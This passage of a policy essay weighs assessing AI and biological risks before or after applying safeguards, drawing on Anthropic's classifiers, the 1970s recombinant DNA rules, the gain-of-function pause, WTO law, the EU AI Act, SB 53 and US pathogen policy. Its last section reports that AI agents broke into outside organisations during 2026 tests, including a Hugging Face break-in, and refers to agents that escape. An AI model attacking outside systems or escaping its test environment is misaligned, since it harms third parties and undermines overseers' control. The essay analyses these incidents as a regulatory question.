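However, these safeguards may have lasted because the risk grew. By the time anyone could have shown that Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic was selling models that it thought had probably crossed the same threshold. Telling whether safeguards stay in place out of inertia or prudence would require a case where a developer found a model safe and kept the restrictions anyway. No such case is known among frontier models, partly because no developer has announced that it found a model safe.

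A safeguard that is never lifted can also be worth having. In the decision model, a permanent safeguard did better than permanent unprotected release when the chance of danger was 5%, and worse when it was 2%. So the possibility that a provisional safeguard will become permanent is mainly a reason not to add one when the risk initially looks very low.

Developers could guard against drift by setting an end date for the safeguard. But if the safeguard lapsed automatically before a slow assessment was finished, the model would be unprotected, and the developer would be back to assessing risk before applying safeguards. A safer rule would require the developer to publish, by a fixed date, what it had learned and why it was keeping, changing or dropping the safeguard. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this, but they don't state what result would allow the company to remove its biological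 classifiers.

The phage laboratory could do this more easily than Anthropic, because its model won't be replaced by a stronger one every few months. It could write to its forty collaborators that it will vet new users for a year and will open the model to anyone if an independent group then fails to adapt it to human viruses.

### Does a safeguard remove the pressure to finish the assessment?

The second objection is harder to answer. Once the safeguard is running, an assessment benefits the developer only if it shows that the model is safe and the developer can drop the safeguard. In the decision model, that saving made a perfect assessment worth 57 units. If engineers cut the safeguard's cost from 2 units a month to 0.2, the assessment is worth 0.95 × 0.2 × 30 = 5.7 units. A cheaper safeguard is good for users, but it removes most of the developer's reason to find out whether the safeguard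 is needed.

Anthropic's record fits this worry to some extent. It promised to continue evaluating Opus 4 and never announced a result. *Section 2*, another third-party summary, says the 2026 policy puts less weight on establishing whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. But the company supported a large laboratory trial, which produced ambiguous results. Slow and inconclusive tests explain the lack of an answer on Opus 4 at least as much as a lack of interest does.

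The pressure also moves to the next threshold. After Anthropic covered known weapons, it introduced new tests for novel ones, including an RNA sequence design task that appeared with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Those tests may soon have the same problem. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for novel weapons, notes that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

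An expensive safeguard would keep up the pressure to assess, but it would also give the company a strong reason to look for evidence that its model is safe, because proving this could save it a lot of money. Williams and Freund saw this distortion in the old policy. With cheap safeguards already in place, the company has less reason to test, but also less reason to bias the result. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky sees an advantage in Risk Reports not blocking anything, because staff can then be more candid in them.

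The people who most need the assessment are usually outside the company. Competitors could use it to decide whether to copy the safeguards, and a university group could use it before posting weights that no classifier will protect. Governments need it to decide whether to impose requirements on either group. None of them benefits from the classifiers Anthropic runs on its own models, and the company bears none of their losses if it leaves the risk unassessed. Someone outside the company would therefore have to require the assessment or pay for it.

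## What order do laws and official rules set?

A government can require the risk assessments that companies have little reason to finish. It must then decide what happens to an AI model until the results arrive. Officials and scientists faced the same choice over laboratory research and imported food long before they faced it over AI.

### Recombinant DNA research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. The group conceded that it was acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

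This voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made strict rules of this kind a condition of its grants, with four levels of physical containment. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

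Hardly anyone had measured the risks when the NIH set those levels. Researchers measured them later, under the containment the rules required. In a maximum-containment laboratory, for example, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria almost never infected mice with it. The NIH relaxed the rules substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

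This is a good example of a provisional safeguard that did not become permanent. Supporters of assessing risk first can also fairly complain that scientists worked for years under burdensome rules against a danger that mostly didn't exist.

Escaped bacteria are comparable to published AI models because they can multiply and nobody could have recalled them. But the biologists could weaken their bacteria, whereas published model weights run on anyone's computer. The bacteria also stayed the same while scientists studied them, so findings from 1979 still applied to the experiments that had worried people in 1974. The phage laboratory's genome model also stays the same, but frontier chatbots keep changing.

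### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread through the air between mammals. Officials asked scientists who already had grants for such work to pause it voluntarily. The pause would last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy.

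The NIH commissioned the assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose report ran to about a thousand pages. Data on laboratory accidents was so poor that Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with unaltered ones and didn't settle on an absolute probability of a pandemic. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, and replaced it with a review of each risky project before funding.

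The research stopped while officials characterised the risk, and a stop is the strictest safeguard available. Only the lasting rules were assess-first, since officials chose them after completing the characterisation. The pause was also too broad, as it initially covered 21 projects and the NIH later let ten of them continue.

A funding pause only stops people who need the money. The phage laboratory would have to obey a condition in its grant, but a company that pays for its own training runs could ignore one. Waiting would also hurt an AI developer more. A virus sample can be stored in a freezer, whereas a frontier AI model withheld for three years would be obsolete, and rivals would probably have released something better.

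### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the clearest legal version of the parallel approach. Under its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country must normally base import restrictions on a risk assessment. This rule is partly meant to stop governments from inventing health worries to protect their own farmers.

Article 5.7 makes an exception when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A country may then restrict imports provisionally, based on the relevant information it has. It must seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and must review the restriction within a reasonable time.

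WTO judges have enforced these conditions. In 1999 they ruled against Japan, which had demanded separate tests of a pest treatment on each variety of apple, cherry and other fruit. Japan hadn't reviewed its rule in time or looked for the missing evidence, which would have been fairly easy to collect. In a later dispute over apples, the judges held that evidence counts as insufficient only if it doesn't allow an adequate risk assessment. A government can't invoke the article just because it distrusts a large body of research.

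The safeguards that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 would probably have met most of these conditions. They are least likely to have met the review condition, since the company never announced whether the model needed those safeguards.

The approach in Article 5.7 works well for hosted models, because a developer can lift a filter much as a country can reopen a border. It is of little use once a model's weights are public.

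### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

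The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. It sets out four steps in order. A developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and returns to the first step.

Safeguards come last on that list, as they would under assess-first. But the developer must finish the whole process before putting the model on the EU market, and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. An unfinished assessment therefore delays the release, rather than delaying the safeguards as it would under assess-first.

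Under the code, developers also run lighter tests before this full assessment, at points they choose in advance, such as a given amount of training compute, and add safeguards in response. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, lists filtering the training data as an example of a safeguard, and this has to happen before anyone can test the finished model. Other examples include limiting access to vetted users and holding back the weights at first.

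Developers must protect a model against theft throughout its life, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The duty does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is a marginal-risk test, since a thief could download the more capable model instead.

Every developer that follows the code must examine a fixed list of risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, even if nobody has first shown that the danger exists. For these risks, the developer defines measurable tiers, at least one of them above the model's current level, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The developer must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate a model's abilities, for later improvements, and for users who get around safeguards. The code cites the precautionary principle for cases where the data don't allow a complete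 assessment.

The developer must send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report justifying the decision to release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, and how the risk with safeguards compares with what the model can do at full ability. The risk with safeguards is close to R₂ in the earlier formula, and the model's full ability is close to R₁.

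But the AI Office doesn't approve the release. It receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, and can give a developer acting in good faith another 15 business days for the full version if the developer submits an interim one. A company can therefore release a model before any official has studied the evidence. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's policy lets the company judge its own argument for safety. The same objection applies here, although a regulator can challenge the argument afterwards.

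Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code, and that Meta did not. Meta still has to obey the Act, and following the code doesn't prove that a company has complied with it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year.

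The experts who drafted the code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. A specialised genome model from a university would almost certainly not be covered, regardless of how well it could modify viruses.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they test for dangerous abilities, apply safeguards based on the results, and review both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

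The law is therefore written as if assessment comes before safeguards, but it leaves the details to the company. A developer can write a framework that applies safeguards early, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, or one that applies them only once a threshold is reached. The developer must then follow the framework it publishes. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework or misleading the public, but SB 53 does not let officials block a release because the model is dangerous. The law is what Casper and colleagues call process regulation.

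SB 53 also specifies what to compare a model with, which is a difficult choice in uplift studies. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a public source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore defend a dangerous answer by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This prevents companies from treating the latest model release as the new baseline.

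New York came closer to a substantive rule. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The amended law still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

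Illinois has gone further by naming development as well as deployment among the activities a state act regulates, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. But the commentary adds that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment, and that regulators reach the training stage only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

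### US policy on risky pathogen research

For a university biologist, rules on pathogen research matter more than laws written for AI companies. In May 2024 the White House published a policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, to take effect a year later. Under the policy, scientists seeking federal money would check whether their work involved a listed pathogen and whether they could reasonably anticipate a dangerous result. Their institution would review their assessment, and the funding agency would weigh the risks against the benefits and approve a plan for reducing the risks before the work began.

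The policy requires a project's risks to be assessed before specific safeguards are designed for it, and the research can proceed only after both steps. Ordinary biosafety rules apply throughout. A laboratory under review therefore already has locked doors and trained staff, and reviewers decide only what to add, whereas most biological AI models have no comparable baseline of safeguards.

The policy barely covers AI. It encourages, but does not require, institutions to oversee computational work that could produce a model able to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The phage laboratory could post its model's weights without violating the policy.

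On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until the new policy was ready. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies. The White House missed its September deadline and had still not published a replacement at the end of 2025. It had also missed a deadline for new rules on screening DNA orders.

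This order repeats the pattern of 2014, when officials imposed a broad halt while they worked out which research was dangerous. If a halt ends only when officials finish a document, any delay in writing it prolongs the halt. Article 5.7 addresses this by requiring a review within a reasonable time, but a WTO panel would rarely hear a case about a funding rule that gives no foreign exporter cause to complain.

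### Who has to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block an AI model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. At least for compulsory restrictions, the draft comes closer to the strong version of assess-first than any of the rules above.

| Rule | Does it fix an order? | Who must show what | What applies meanwhile |
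|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes: assess, decide, add safeguards if needed, then release | The developer must justify why the risk is acceptable | The new model stays off the EU market |
| SB 53 | Loosely, through the developer's own framework | The developer must disclose its assessment honestly | Whatever the framework prescribes |
| RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | No duties until it takes effect |
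| 2024 US pathogen policy | Yes: review, approved plan, then research | Scientists and institutions must flag the work; the funder decides | The research waits, and ordinary biosafety rules apply |
| May 2025 order | Suspension first, then a new policy | Agencies decide which work counts as dangerous | No federal funding for that work |
| Draft bill circulated by Anthropic | Yes: proof of risk, then a block | The government must convince a court | The government can't block the model |

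The burden of proof matters most when test results are inconclusive, as they often are in biology. A developer with such results would struggle to justify a release without safeguards under the EU code, whereas the draft bill would make it hard for a government to stop the same release.

To illustrate the gap, suppose in the earlier decision model that a dangerous AI model would do 10,000 units of harm a month, and keep the other invented values. Hosting a model with a safeguard then loses 2 + 4,000*p* units a month, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, while withholding it loses 50. Withholding is better once *p* exceeds 1.2%. If a court wouldn't accept a risk as imminent until danger was more likely than not, the government would have to leave the model available whenever *p* was between 1.2% and 50%.

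There are still reasons to make a government prove its case. Officials can be wrong, or can use a safety power against a company they dislike, and a court order to withdraw a popular model would disrupt many people who did nothing wrong. The bill's high standard would also leave developers free to apply safeguards voluntarily. The case for that standard is weakest for open weights, because a court cannot recall them once they are released.

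European officials also need evidence before they intervene. Under the AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to add safeguards if the Commission's own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. That is a lower threshold than imminent catastrophe, and the Commission doesn't have to go to court first.

Specialists disagree about how much force this power has. The Next Web reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and to fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, says that the AI Office can't restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. The disagreement comes partly from the Act's wording. The Commission may *request* that a developer restrict, withdraw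 or recall a model, and may fine one that refuses, so a very rich company could in principle pay the fine and keep selling.

### Does EU law reach a model that is still being tested?

The first real test of these powers involves models under assessment. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026, the Commission opened talks with both companies. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI developers, according to MLex. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The AI Office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models.

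The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong defence. The Act doesn't apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research reads this as covering everything before internal or external deployment, including training and experiments. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before release. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, the model with the largest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI had kept inside the company.

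Other parts of the law support the opposite conclusion. The research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is, in an obvious sense, outside the laboratory, even if nobody intended that. The Act's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the next sentence in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research.

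The word "sole" may matter a great deal. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product it sells. A model that only attempts benchmark tasks probably wouldn't count, but one that also writes the code for a company's chatbot might, even if no customer uses it directly. Andrš similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that companies can't assume an in-house model is out of scope.

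The Commission told MLex that it would decide case by case whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the law would need an update if the exemption covered agents that escape.

The duty to report incidents raises the same difficulty. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

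California avoids some of this uncertainty because SB 53 expressly covers internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries wouldn't stop an agent during a test, but the company would have to examine the danger earlier than if the requirement applied only at product launch.

If the EU Act's research exemption is as broad as companies might claim, the Act requires safeguards at release but almost nothing while a company finds out what its model can do. Legislators could leave most research exempt and still require containment whenever a company tests a powerful model's hacking ability with safeguards off.
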